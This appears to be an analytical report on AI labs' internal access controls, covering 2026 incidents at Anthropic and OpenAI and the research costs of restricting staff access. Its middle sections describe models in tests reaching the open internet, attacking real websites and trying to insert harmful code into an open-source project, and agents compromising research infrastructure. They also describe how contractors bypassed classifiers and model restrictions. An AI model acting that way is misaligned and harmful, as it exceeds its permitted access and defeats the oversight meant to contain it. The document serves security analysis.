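Anthropic pays people to talk to its models and rate the answers, and uses the results to improve the models. Many of them work for outside vendors and use what the company calls human feedback platforms. The blocking classifiers should have covered these platforms, because Anthropic intended the flag that turns off the classifiers for internal use only.

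The company does exempt some outsiders. In October 2024, while still building the classifiers, it planned to check how trustworthy a partner was and whether the intended use was beneficial before relaxing safeguards for that partner. The plan, still on a policy page from Anthropic (2026), relied on this vetting to make up for the weaker safeguards.

The vendors' workers were exempted without being vetted because their traffic carried the internal flag. The most detailed press account is The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which quotes the report. The classifiers did not run on any traffic through the feedback platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026.

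Roughly 50,000 people had this access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with a model instead of only rating a fixed set of answers. The vendors vetted them, but Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. It wrote that before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer, someone who tries to draw harmful answers out of a model so that the company can fix the problem.

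The number of people matters here even if nearly all of them were honest. At the illustrative 0.1% yearly chance of compromise used earlier, a group of 50,000 would include about 50 compromised people on average. Reducing the chance of even one to 5% would require each person's risk to be about one in a million, and no vendor can guarantee that through background checks.

The flag also stopped the logging of what the classifiers would have caught, so reviewers received no warnings. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, but nobody had a particular reason to read them. The Next Web does not explain how a flag for internal use came to apply to vendors' traffic, or who eventually noticed.

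The system apparently treated internal traffic as trusted, although many of the people behind it worked for other companies. The case suggests that contractors need their own tier, with full safeguards by default. Labs should also control blocking and recording separately, so that reviewers still receive flags when blocking is off.

A lab can catch this kind of gap with a simple test. It chooses a harmless phrase that its classifiers must always block, and has software send it every day from one account in each tier. If Anthropic had done this from a vendor's account in May 2025, it would have found the problem on the first day, when the model replied. A recertification like the one described earlier might have missed it, because a reviewer who confirms that a contractor may use a model doesn't usually check whether the model's safeguards are on.

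### How Anthropic looked for misuse afterwards

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed into the models during those eleven months and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about three to four a day. If the original classifiers would have flagged close to that many, eleven months without a single flag should have looked suspicious.

The flagged transcripts included some from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure.

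| Source of the transcripts | Flagged | Staff reportedly read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff read 92 transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

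The review is good evidence against open, widespread misuse but much weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person. Anthropic named red-teaming as a job that an attacker could have taken, and someone in that job could have explained questions about pathogens as part of the work. Staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts (8%). If 34 of the 378 had contained real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in 20. The published account also doesn't mention anyone reading the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams, where misuse by an employee would have appeared.

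Anthropic also argued that most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, the company believes that serious help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. But a person can have many short conversations, and the average worker had about 2,660 exchanges, or eight a day for eleven months. In the same report, Anthropic justifies keeping customers' data for 30 days by pointing out that the requests behind a weapons project may look harmless individually. A search for harmful content in individual transcripts could miss such a project for the same reason.

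thezvi questions whether an attacker needs weeks at all. Someone who has solved every problem but one could get a great deal from a single answer. Which view is right depends on what stops real weapon makers, and the transcripts cannot settle that.

### The revised rating of February's risk

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, nine months into the gap, and rated the risk from already known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low. It has since changed that rating to low, because the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". (The August report also raised the rating for misaligned models from very low to low, but for a different reason.)

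The change of label is hard to interpret, since thezvi doubts that "very low" and "low" have strict definitions. More usefully, Anthropic also concluded from the discovery that it is more likely than it had thought to have similar gaps it doesn't know about. A risk report can only assess the routes to a model that its writers have listed, and this route was missing even though 50,000 people used it.

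A lab could avoid this by starting from the servers that run its models instead of from its organisation chart. The servers would refuse any request that doesn't come from a known group of users with a known set of safeguards. This check would also produce an up-to-date list of the groups for the next risk report.

### The contractors' API key

The second failure took place on the same platforms. Anthropic's contractors should have been able to use only the models assigned to their work, and only through the platform. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in the platform to obtain an API key, a string of characters that a program sends to prove that it may use a service. They used the key to reach other models.

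The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of them, it gave access to Mythos Preview without blocking classifiers for biology, so a contractor who got past the limit on models faced no second safeguard on that subject. The company learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026, cut off access within 90 minutes and closed the flaw the same day. According to Anthropic, nobody took model weights, reached customer data or broke into its core networks.

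Anthropic responded quickly, in ninety minutes, but that time is counted from when somebody told it about the access. Two weeks of access is also long enough to collect answers for distillation, which thezvi considers a much bigger worry than biological weapons in this case. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

The contractors did not need a key that gave access to several models. If the platform had used a separate key for each task, limited to one model version, the thieves would have gained little more than they already had. The key's access may also have expanded while they held it, since Mythos Preview was reachable for only part of that time. The simplest explanation is that the key covered whatever models the platform could use and that Anthropic added a new one. A permission for "the current internal model" likewise extends to each new model.

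### The Discord group that used Mythos Preview

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without authorisation. They met in a private chat channel on Discord to gather information about unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web, they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for a third-party contractor. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that the group had used the model regularly since the day it was announced, though not for cybersecurity.

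This may be the incident that Anthropic described in August. The table compares the two accounts.

| | Anthropic's report in August | Bloomberg's report in April |
|---|---|---|
| People | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors | A handful of Discord users, one of them a contractor |
| Method | A key obtained through a flaw in a platform | A contractor's access and a guess at the model's web address |
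| Place | A vendor's environment | A vendor's environment |
| Duration | About two weeks for Mythos Preview | Two weeks, from 7 to 21 April |

Bloomberg's and Anthropic's accounts probably describe the same event. The month, place and duration match, and the two methods are compatible, because a program needs both an address and a key to reach the model. Bloomberg's questions may have been the outside tip. But Anthropic's account mentions only contractors, while most of the group Bloomberg described may have had no connection with a vendor. The Next Web covered both stories and did not link them in its August article. If the events were separate, two groups got into Mythos Preview through vendors in the same month, which would reflect worse on Anthropic's controls.

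The group's guess was fairly easy to make. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) explains that the group's members knew how Anthropic formatted the addresses of its other models. They also had reason to look for a new model after Anthropic's accidental leak in March, which Fortune had reported.

The system should have refused access even after a correct guess, since Saltzer and Schroeder's principles require it to check every access. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, Shane Fry of the company RunSafe Security said that the users had reportedly just changed a model name. Fry was repeating others' reports, so this is weak evidence, but it would be consistent with a key that worked for more than one model. A lab can assume that outsiders will learn the names of its unreleased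 models and make sure that knowing a name doesn't grant access.

### Models that reached the internet during tests

Other failures in 2026 involved people who were authorized to use the model. In July, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, which was available only by invitation, with its normal safeguards removed and internet access. According to ai.rud.is, the institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models between 25 and 28 July. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets online. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, including an attempt to slip harmful code into an open-source project. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cybersecurity classifiers turned off, took the other two.

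Stricter vetting of the testers would not have prevented this, because their permission covered a dangerous version of the model and let it act on the open internet. An access tier for models with reduced safeguards should therefore also specify which networks the model can reach. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to best practices.

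Internet access was deliberate in the institute's test but a mistake in one of Anthropic's own evaluations. thezvi writes that models had access to the open internet 141,006 times, and that this led to three hacks of real websites. Anthropic noticed the mistake only when similar trouble at OpenAI prompted it to search its past tests.

The closest cases at another company are OpenAI's. The Next Web mentions that OpenAI disclosed two more models escaping their tests, and thezvi describes a series of failures at OpenAI that ended in a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Unlike the flag and the API key, which concern what people could do with a model, these cases concern what a model could reach. They are evidence that OpenAI's limits on its models failed, but they don't show whether its limits on staff and contractors did.

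### How the failures came to light

Anthropic's monitoring does not seem to have raised the first alarm in any case where the means of discovery is public. An outsider reported the API key, missing computing jobs led to the discovery of the unmonitored agents, and another company's problems prompted the search that found the unintended internet access. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents behind the higher misalignment rating all took place in traffic that Anthropic's monitor sampled at a rate of only 0.2%. At that rate, there is an 18% chance that the monitor checks at least one request in a run of 100.

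The monitoring may be better than it appears from these cases. Problems that monitoring catches early usually do little damage and attract little attention, so the best-known failures are the ones it missed. Still, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

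### Why most of the record comes from Anthropic

Nearly all the detail in these cases comes from Anthropic, because it disclosed the most. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards. This lack of disclosure is not evidence that access controls at OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI work better than Anthropic's. If two companies each had ten such failures in a year, and one published eight while the other published one, the more open company would appear to have had eight times as many.

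Anthropic says it discloses these failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. The feedback platforms are a good place to start, because other companies also pay outside workers to rate their models. Before April 2026, Anthropic had never looked at which safeguards applied to those workers.

Anthropic's own record is incomplete too. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, messages and code, and had it review the draft section on misalignment. Its review, which took 24 minutes, described the section as candid but criticized Anthropic for removing an entire incident that was among the most informative about how the models behave, and suggested publishing it in a more abstract form. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. thezvi found the report moderately reassuring, assuming it covers most failures of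 this size, but would read it very differently if it covered only a small fraction of them.

The public still depends mainly on Anthropic's word for the number of people affected, the search for misuse and the 90-minute response in the two contractor cases. In October, METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It covered the misalignment section, but the feedback platforms and the API key appear in the section on biological and chemical weapons. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing.

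## What restricting access costs in research speed

A separate key for each task would have kept the contractors away from Mythos Preview without slowing anybody down, but most limits on staff access do delay some work. An engineer without the newest model takes longer to write the same program, and a tester waiting for permission may spend the morning on something less useful. A company needs to estimate these losses to tell whether a limit is worth having.

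### Six different costs

Restricting access usually slows research most by taking away the model's help, because this affects people without access all day. How much they lose depends on how much better the newest model is than the best one they may still use, so they lose less than they would with no AI at all. The loss can grow as other sources of help disappear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents took over this work, and one team stopped holding the sessions. A researcher who lost access to the agents would now have fewer people to ask.

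Waiting for approval costs time only when someone needs access, and the amount depends on what they can do in the meantime.

Teams duplicate work when one solves a problem that another has already solved in secret. This duplication is hard to see because the people who could recognise it aren't allowed to discuss their work with each other.

Secrecy also prevents chance discoveries, such as an idea from a remark at lunch or a glance at another team's results. The 180 researchers in the hypothetical lab form 16,110 possible pairs. If the lab divides them into nine compartments of 20, only 1,710 pairs, or about 11%, can still talk freely. Most of the other pairs would never have had anything useful to tell each other, so output falls by far less than 89%, but nobody knows in advance which conversations would be useful.

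Administration takes little staff time by comparison. In the examples so far, the lab's testers, researchers and custodians make about 2,660 requests and renewals a year. If each takes 15 minutes of the requester's time and 15 of the approver's, the total is 1,330 hours, which is less than one full-time job. Building the controls takes much more staff time. Anthropic, for example, moved about 150 engineers to security and related work.

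Finally, some people leave because they are denied access. METR (2026) quoted software developers from a study in which they had to do some tasks without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two with it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. A researcher who feels this way may well accept a competitor's offer. If the lab excluded 300 people and 2% of them left each year as a result, it would lose six people a year. If each took half a year to replace, the lab would lose three person-years, or 0.3% of its work. Those six would also take what they know to a competitor, which could cause the kind of leak the limit was meant to prevent.

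### A worked example

Suppose an unreleased model makes each person m times as productive as they would be with the best alternative, and the lab excludes a share f of its staff. With full access, average output per person is m. With the restriction, it is (1 − f)m + f, because excluded staff produce 1 each. The share of output lost is therefore:

*loss = f(m − 1)/m*

If access to an unreleased model raises a staff member's output to 1.3 times what it would be without the model, and the lab excludes 30% of its staff, average output falls from 1.3 to 1.21 times that baseline, a loss of 6.9%. A project that would have taken six months would then take about two weeks longer.

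Suppose the other 70% have to wait for approvals. While they wait, they lose only the extra 0.3 if they can keep using the older model, or the full 1.3 if they can't work at all. The table gives the total loss, including the 6.9% from exclusion.

| Waiting time per person with access | Loss if they use the older model meanwhile | Loss if they can't work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| One hour a week | 7.3% | 8.7% |
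| Half a day a week | 8.5% | 13.9% |
| One day a week | 10.2% | 20.9% |

Exclusion slows research more than delay does in most of these cases. For people who can't do anything else while they wait, the two slow it about equally when waiting takes half a day a week. For people who can use the older model, waiting would have to take up 43% of their working time to slow research as much as exclusion does. A lab can therefore greatly reduce how much approvals slow research by making sure that people always have something to work with.

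The loss also depends on who is excluded. If the average gain is still 30% but the excluded staff would have gained only 10%, the loss falls from 6.9% to 2.3%. In the hypothetical lab, the 400 business staff without access to the new model probably resemble this group more than the engineers do.

Limits on access to the weights slow research even less. If the lab stops 980 of its 1,000 people from copying the files, only a few researchers who study the model's internals work more slowly.

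The formula leaves out duplicated work, chance discoveries, and the ways one person's output depends on another's. If one excluded engineer maintains a program that everyone uses, the whole lab waits for that engineer.

### How much staff depend on internal models

The value 1.3 is only an illustration. OpenAI's figures suggest that the gain from AI as a whole is larger, at least for researchers. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher there was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every day of human work.

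The median had reached $2,400 a day by October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's follow-up report. The agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Some of this improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

Spending on AI doesn't measure how much people gain from using it. OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. After a 40% cut, each remaining person would have to produce 1.67 times as much to maintain the team's output, so the median respondent seems to value the agents about as much as that gain in productivity.

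Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their research may be unreliable. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey to judge this speedup, because earlier METR studies had found that people struggle to estimate it accurately. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one.

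These figures also mix released and unreleased models, whereas m measures only what the unreleased model adds, which can be small. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the company's capability index, with wide error bars. An engineer with access to Mythos 5 but not Model 2 might hardly notice the difference, while one limited to public models would probably notice it every day.

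### From staff output to research progress

A lab that loses 6.9% of its staff's output may lose less than 6.9% of its progress, because some of the work is waiting for training runs, which take the same time however productive the staff are. With 6.9% less output, the same work takes 7.4% more staff time, but if half of a project's time goes on training runs, the whole project takes only 3.7% longer. Thomas Kwa, whose model of Anthropic's coding gains some of his colleagues at METR dispute, considers a related limit, which is that even instant coding can't more than double what people produce if everything else takes half their time and can't go any faster.

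The strength of this effect is disputed. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require staff productivity gains about ten times as large as those it had observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took this to mean a gain of about 40 times, and argued in its commentary *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that such a gain would far more than double progress.

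The disagreement makes a large difference to how much access limits slow research. Suppose progress grows as a fixed power of staff output. If a 40-fold increase in output only doubles progress, the power is about 0.19 (ln 2 / ln 40), and losing 6.9% of output slows progress by 1.3%. If the power is 0.5, the same loss slows progress by 3.5%.

Later evidence fits Anthropic's estimate poorly. In August, the company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR staff then spent eleven weeks at the company and estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Either Anthropic's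 staff had become vastly more productive in a few months, or progress responds to their productivity more strongly than the company had assumed.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On that estimate, progress would fall from 1.9 to about 1.2 times the old rate, or by 38%, if nobody at Anthropic could use AI. Excluding some of the staff from one model must slow progress far less. However, METR stressed that it was uncertain, and the estimate did not come from a controlled experiment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. This secrecy prevents outsiders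 from checking the estimate properly.

### What happened when OpenAI confined Astra

OpenAI has published one of the few measurements of what happens when a lab restricts its strongest model. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra, a model still in development, might have critical cyberattack abilities. OpenAI then required researchers to run it only in more secure environments. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

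These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power. Of every 100 units, they lost about 15 and other models gained about 13, apparently because researchers reassigned most of the freed machines. The total fell by only about two.

The real loss was probably larger than 2%, because researchers presumably considered their work on Astra more valuable than the work that replaced it. If the replacement work was worth 80% as much, the loss was about 5%, and if half as much, about 9%. OpenAI measured only how computing power was allocated over one week, not what the experiments achieved. A team can fill a week with postponed experiments on an older model, but it may run out of useful ones after a few months.

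An earlier restriction had a larger effect. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and then restored it with many more limits. Computing use for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new environment. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, so the chart doesn't separate the effect of the limits from that of the pause. Still, a lab should expect a new restriction to slow research more in its first weeks than later.

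### Anthropic's mock secure research environment

In February 2026, Anthropic listed a "mock secure research environment" among possible experimental security projects, partly to find out how extreme security would affect productivity. The project would simulate the company's main research work on a very small scale, with isolated networks, a few tightly limited remote connections called "green lines", and physical protections to match.

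The company selected the project in April and planned to complete the first phase, an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, by 15 May. In May, it postponed the deadline to 30 September. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the one to two years in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype and broadly met the substance of the goal. Most of the effort had gone into prototype environments where staff do real kinds of work to test how much productivity they lose. The team had also studied which systems would take longest to change before the company could work without outside connections. It had mostly set aside the physical protections. Anthropic had completed the inventory and begun putting the controls listed in it into production.

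The October update contains no productivity figures and doesn't mention the preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. It describes testing what cost the environments "will incur", so the tests may still be going on. Anthropic plans to run models in isolated environments in the near future, which suggests that it found the cost acceptable for at least that use. Running models is easier to isolate than research because a server that answers prompts keeps doing the same job, while researchers constantly need new software and data from outside.

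Even good figures from this project would leave out some of the ways that restricting access slows research. A small simulation can show how much longer it takes to install a program or move a file, but not how many ideas a company of several thousand people would miss if its teams stopped talking to each other, or how many researchers would resign after a year in a room without internet access. The prototype also lacks most of the physical controls, which are probably among the measures staff would dislike most.

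Anthropic could publish a ratio, such as the time a standard set of research tasks takes inside the environment divided by the time it takes outside. This would reveal little about its defences. Other companies and governments, which now have no measured figures, could use the ratio to judge proposals for isolated networks.

### The Manhattan Project

The best-known historical case is the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it from 1942, divided its knowledge into compartments much like those in RAND's 2026 study. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he argued that this improved efficiency as well as security because it made people "stick to their knitting".

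Leo Szilard, one of the project's physicists, disagreed, telling Congress after the war that compartments had delayed the bomb by about 18 months because people who each had half of an important insight were not allowed to combine what they knew. His main example was the failure to realise that the project could separate enough of the rare form of uranium for a bomb. British scientists had settled this question by 1941, before Groves took over, so Groves's own rules can't have caused that delay.

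Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, was an exception to compartmentalization. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves to let scientists there discuss their work fairly freely, including at a regular colloquium. The physicist Edward Condon still resigned as Oppenheimer's deputy after about six weeks, partly over Groves's security rules.

Richard Feynman, who also worked at Los Alamos, recalled some thirty years later that a group of young technicians ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what they were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them the purpose, they solved nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. The group had also found a way to run several problems at once. Feynman credited that improvement to their new enthusiasm, but the change of method could have helped on its own.

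Secrecy made the work dangerous as well as slow. At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee plant that separated the uranium, staff were storing it without knowing that much less of it is needed to start a chain reaction when it is dissolved in water. Emilio Segrè, a visiting physicist from Los Alamos, noticed the danger. The plant's managers could fix it only after the army let Los Alamos explain the physics to them.

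Historians dispute whether the compartments slowed the Manhattan Project overall. They rely heavily on the recollections of participants such as Groves and Szilard, who had strong views about each other, and they cannot test how the project would have gone without compartments. They also disagree about what secrecy achieved. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos, the site where scientists spoke most freely. This supports Groves's fear of open discussion, although estimates of how much time the spies saved the Soviet programme vary.

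Patents from the same war offer broader evidence. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 American patent applications that the government had ordered inventors to keep secret. The orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but they appear to have reduced and delayed later inventions that built on it. Compartments within a company work by the same mechanism, since people can't build on ideas they have never heard of. The size of the effect may not carry over, because the orders kept knowledge from a whole country rather than from colleagues.

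### Safety researchers need the strongest models too

When a lab restricts access, alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as their developers intend, lose time like everyone else. They also lose the chance to study the newest model, and findings about an older one may not hold for it. Many also need versions without safeguards.

OpenAI's July restrictions illustrate how much safety work depends on access to the model. Between 20 July and 6 August, OpenAI used most of the computing power it still gave to Astra-class experiments to test whether new safety and security measures worked. If it had shut everybody out of the model, it could not have found out whether its fixes were good enough to restore access.

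Access limits slow research even more when they keep staff from using automated systems. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic compared an automated system for attacking its biological weapons classifiers with outsiders who competed for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human attempt on all 24 combinations of question and classifier. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human competitions took weeks to months. A safety team without access to such a system could do the same work by hand, but might not find the weaknesses until after the company had released the classifier.

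Access rules can also change how much of a lab's output is safety work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers and engineers work on safety, and the newest model makes each person 1.3 times as productive. If everyone has access, safety accounts for 10% of total output. If only the safety staff lack access, its share falls to 7.9%. If only they have access, it rises to 12.6%. A lab that opens a model to its safety teams a month before everyone else therefore protects itself against a dangerous model and gives safety work a temporary advantage, without slowing those teams.

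Slower research doesn't justify permanent access for every safety researcher. Those who study dangerous behaviour often ask for the most dangerous combination of access, a model without refusals plus some control over its internals. Much of their work also doesn't need the newest model. A team can build and debug a monitor on an older model, then spend a few days testing whether it still works on the new one. If a lab approves short-term access quickly and provides older models in the meantime, safety teams can keep most of their speed without standing access.

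### The argument that research should be slower

Many people in the industry would not regard a 7% slowdown as a loss. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI wrote that having good reasons to automate research doesn't make rapid self-improvement desirable. Anthropic is preparing a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due in January 2027, because automation could make progress faster than safety measures or governments can follow. If speed is itself a danger, slower research is a weaker reason to reject an access limit.

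Access limits are a clumsy way to slow research. When OpenAI restricted access to Astra, most of the computing power moved to other models, so the company kept experimenting at nearly the same rate. A limit that covers everyone also slows the staff working to make the model safe. A company that wants a slower pace can cap computing power or pause training, as OpenAI did for two weeks. Wanting to slow down makes the lost speed easier to accept, but an access limit still has to be justified by the misuse or theft it prevents.

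Competition makes even a small slowdown hard to accept. In the worked example, a lab that loses 6.9% of its output falls about 25 days behind an otherwise equal competitor in a year. It falls further behind if each model speeds up work on its successor. An agreement among companies would remove much of this competitive pressure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures, including the share of its research led by AI, to change if the industry coordinated on the pace of development.

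A purely self-interested company still has a reason to accept some delay, because theft would also erase its lead. Suppose a stolen model would wipe out a six-month lead. Losing 25 days a year to a restriction is then worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 14 percentage points, which is a large reduction to expect from limiting who may chat with a model. If the lab excludes only the staff who gain least from access, the delay falls to about eight days and the required reduction to less than five points. Restricting permission to copy the weights causes almost no delay, so almost any reduction in risk justifies it. The calculation leaves out the harm that a stolen or misused model could do to people outside the company, and a company that ignores this harm will choose weaker limits than the public would want.

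## What the companies' published safety frameworks promise

Outsiders who want stronger limits on staff access than a company would choose for itself can start with the company's public promises. Many leading developers have published a safety framework, which names the dangerous abilities the developer tests for and the protections it will add when a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, all of which include provisions on accountability and on updating the policy.

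### Promises, descriptions and evidence

If a company writes in its framework that two people "will approve" every copy of the weights, it has made a promise, and outsiders can complain if the company breaks it. If it writes that two people "approve" every copy, it has only described its current practice, which it can change without breaking its word. Neither wording is evidence that the approvals happen. The NSA promised a two-person rule in 2013, and an audit published three years later found that the agency had only partly introduced it.

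Anthropic's descriptions of protections in its risk reports are weak promises, because the company must either keep to them or report noteworthy changes, generally in a later risk report. It could therefore drop its two-person rule for model weights, but it would eventually have to disclose this. Risk reports come out every three to six months, so the public might learn of the change half a year late.

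OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mostly describes its access controls. It also mentions some evidence, SOC 2 Type II audits, in which outside auditors test whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. It doesn't give the auditors' findings or identify the access controls they tested.

### Three companies' answers to the same questions

OpenAI has two current safety frameworks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets new legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) calls the older *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The table compares both with the policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

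| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025; Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Does it cover models used only internally? | Some, including any used for large-scale autonomous research | Some, including agents that are a large advance in ability | Large-scale internal rollouts above certain thresholds |
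| Does it limit use, or only access to weights? | Mainly weights; limits on all insiders are a recommendation | Mainly weights and the interfaces that reach them | It requires a review of the rollout and sets security levels |
| Does it name roles, two-person approval or access reviews? | Roles and two-person approval, but in separate documents | Two-person approval and regular access reviews | It names safety reviews of rollouts |
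| What triggers stricter rules? | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons or to automate research, or heavy reliance on AI that could commit sabotage | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | "Critical" and "Tracked" capability levels |
| How binding is the wording? | Firm on reporting; security goals are not "hard commitments" | Firm on halting work at Critical; access controls are descriptions | It "aims to address" severe risks and relies on internal judgement |

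The frameworks cover access to a model's weights in more detail than permission to chat with the model. OpenAI, for example, limits "interface access to model parameters" to authorised staff, regularly reviews their access and caps how fast they can use it. These limits clearly apply to a researcher who runs code alongside the weights, but less clearly to an engineer who only exchanges messages with the model.

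Anthropic's most detailed text on roles is an October 2024 plan that it called "non-binding". The plan included several clearance levels, separate permissions for each role, and research tools that don't give direct access to the weights. Anthropic also planned to set up decoy model weights that would trigger an alarm if anyone opened them. Its current policy mentions "regular-clearance" staff, which suggests that the company did introduce clearance levels, but doesn't specify which models staff at each level may use.

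Anthropic's risk reports do not have to cover some internal models that staff could misuse. A report must include an internal model if its risk of acting against its developers or automating AI research could be much greater than that of earlier models. A helpful-only version that gave staff better help with pathogens, but was no more likely to misbehave by itself, would not meet this test, though Anthropic may include it voluntarily.

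### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

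OpenAI requires the full set of safeguards during development only for models that have reached the Critical level or that it expects to reach that level, but models at the High level also need security controls at that stage. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment, because it might be able to break out of the systems that contain and monitor it.

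Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High in biology does not need safeguards against misuse until the company releases it. If its security controls met the High standard, OpenAI could let much of its staff use the unreleased model without refusals or classifiers and still comply with this rule. An employee who wanted help with a weapon would then face fewer obstacles than a customer.

OpenAI accepts several arguments that a model is safe from malicious users. One, "trust-based access", is that the people who get access won't use the model to cause severe harm. This is reasonable for 50 vetted testers but much weaker for several thousand employees. Even for the testers, it doesn't cover an intruder who has taken over one of their accounts.

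OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves a lot to the judgement of the company's managers. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI describes its list of possible safeguards as illustrative. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomed the attention to misaligned models during internal deployment. But it objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

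OpenAI can also adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than that competitor. The last condition is hard to apply to staff access because companies publish so little about who can use their internal models.

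### Astra reached Critical while OpenAI was rewriting the rules

In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update its framework before it had one. It would "halt further development" of any model at that level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the early evidence about Astra, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already under way. Some Astra training and testing continued under the new security requirements, while a significant number of jobs remained paused. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

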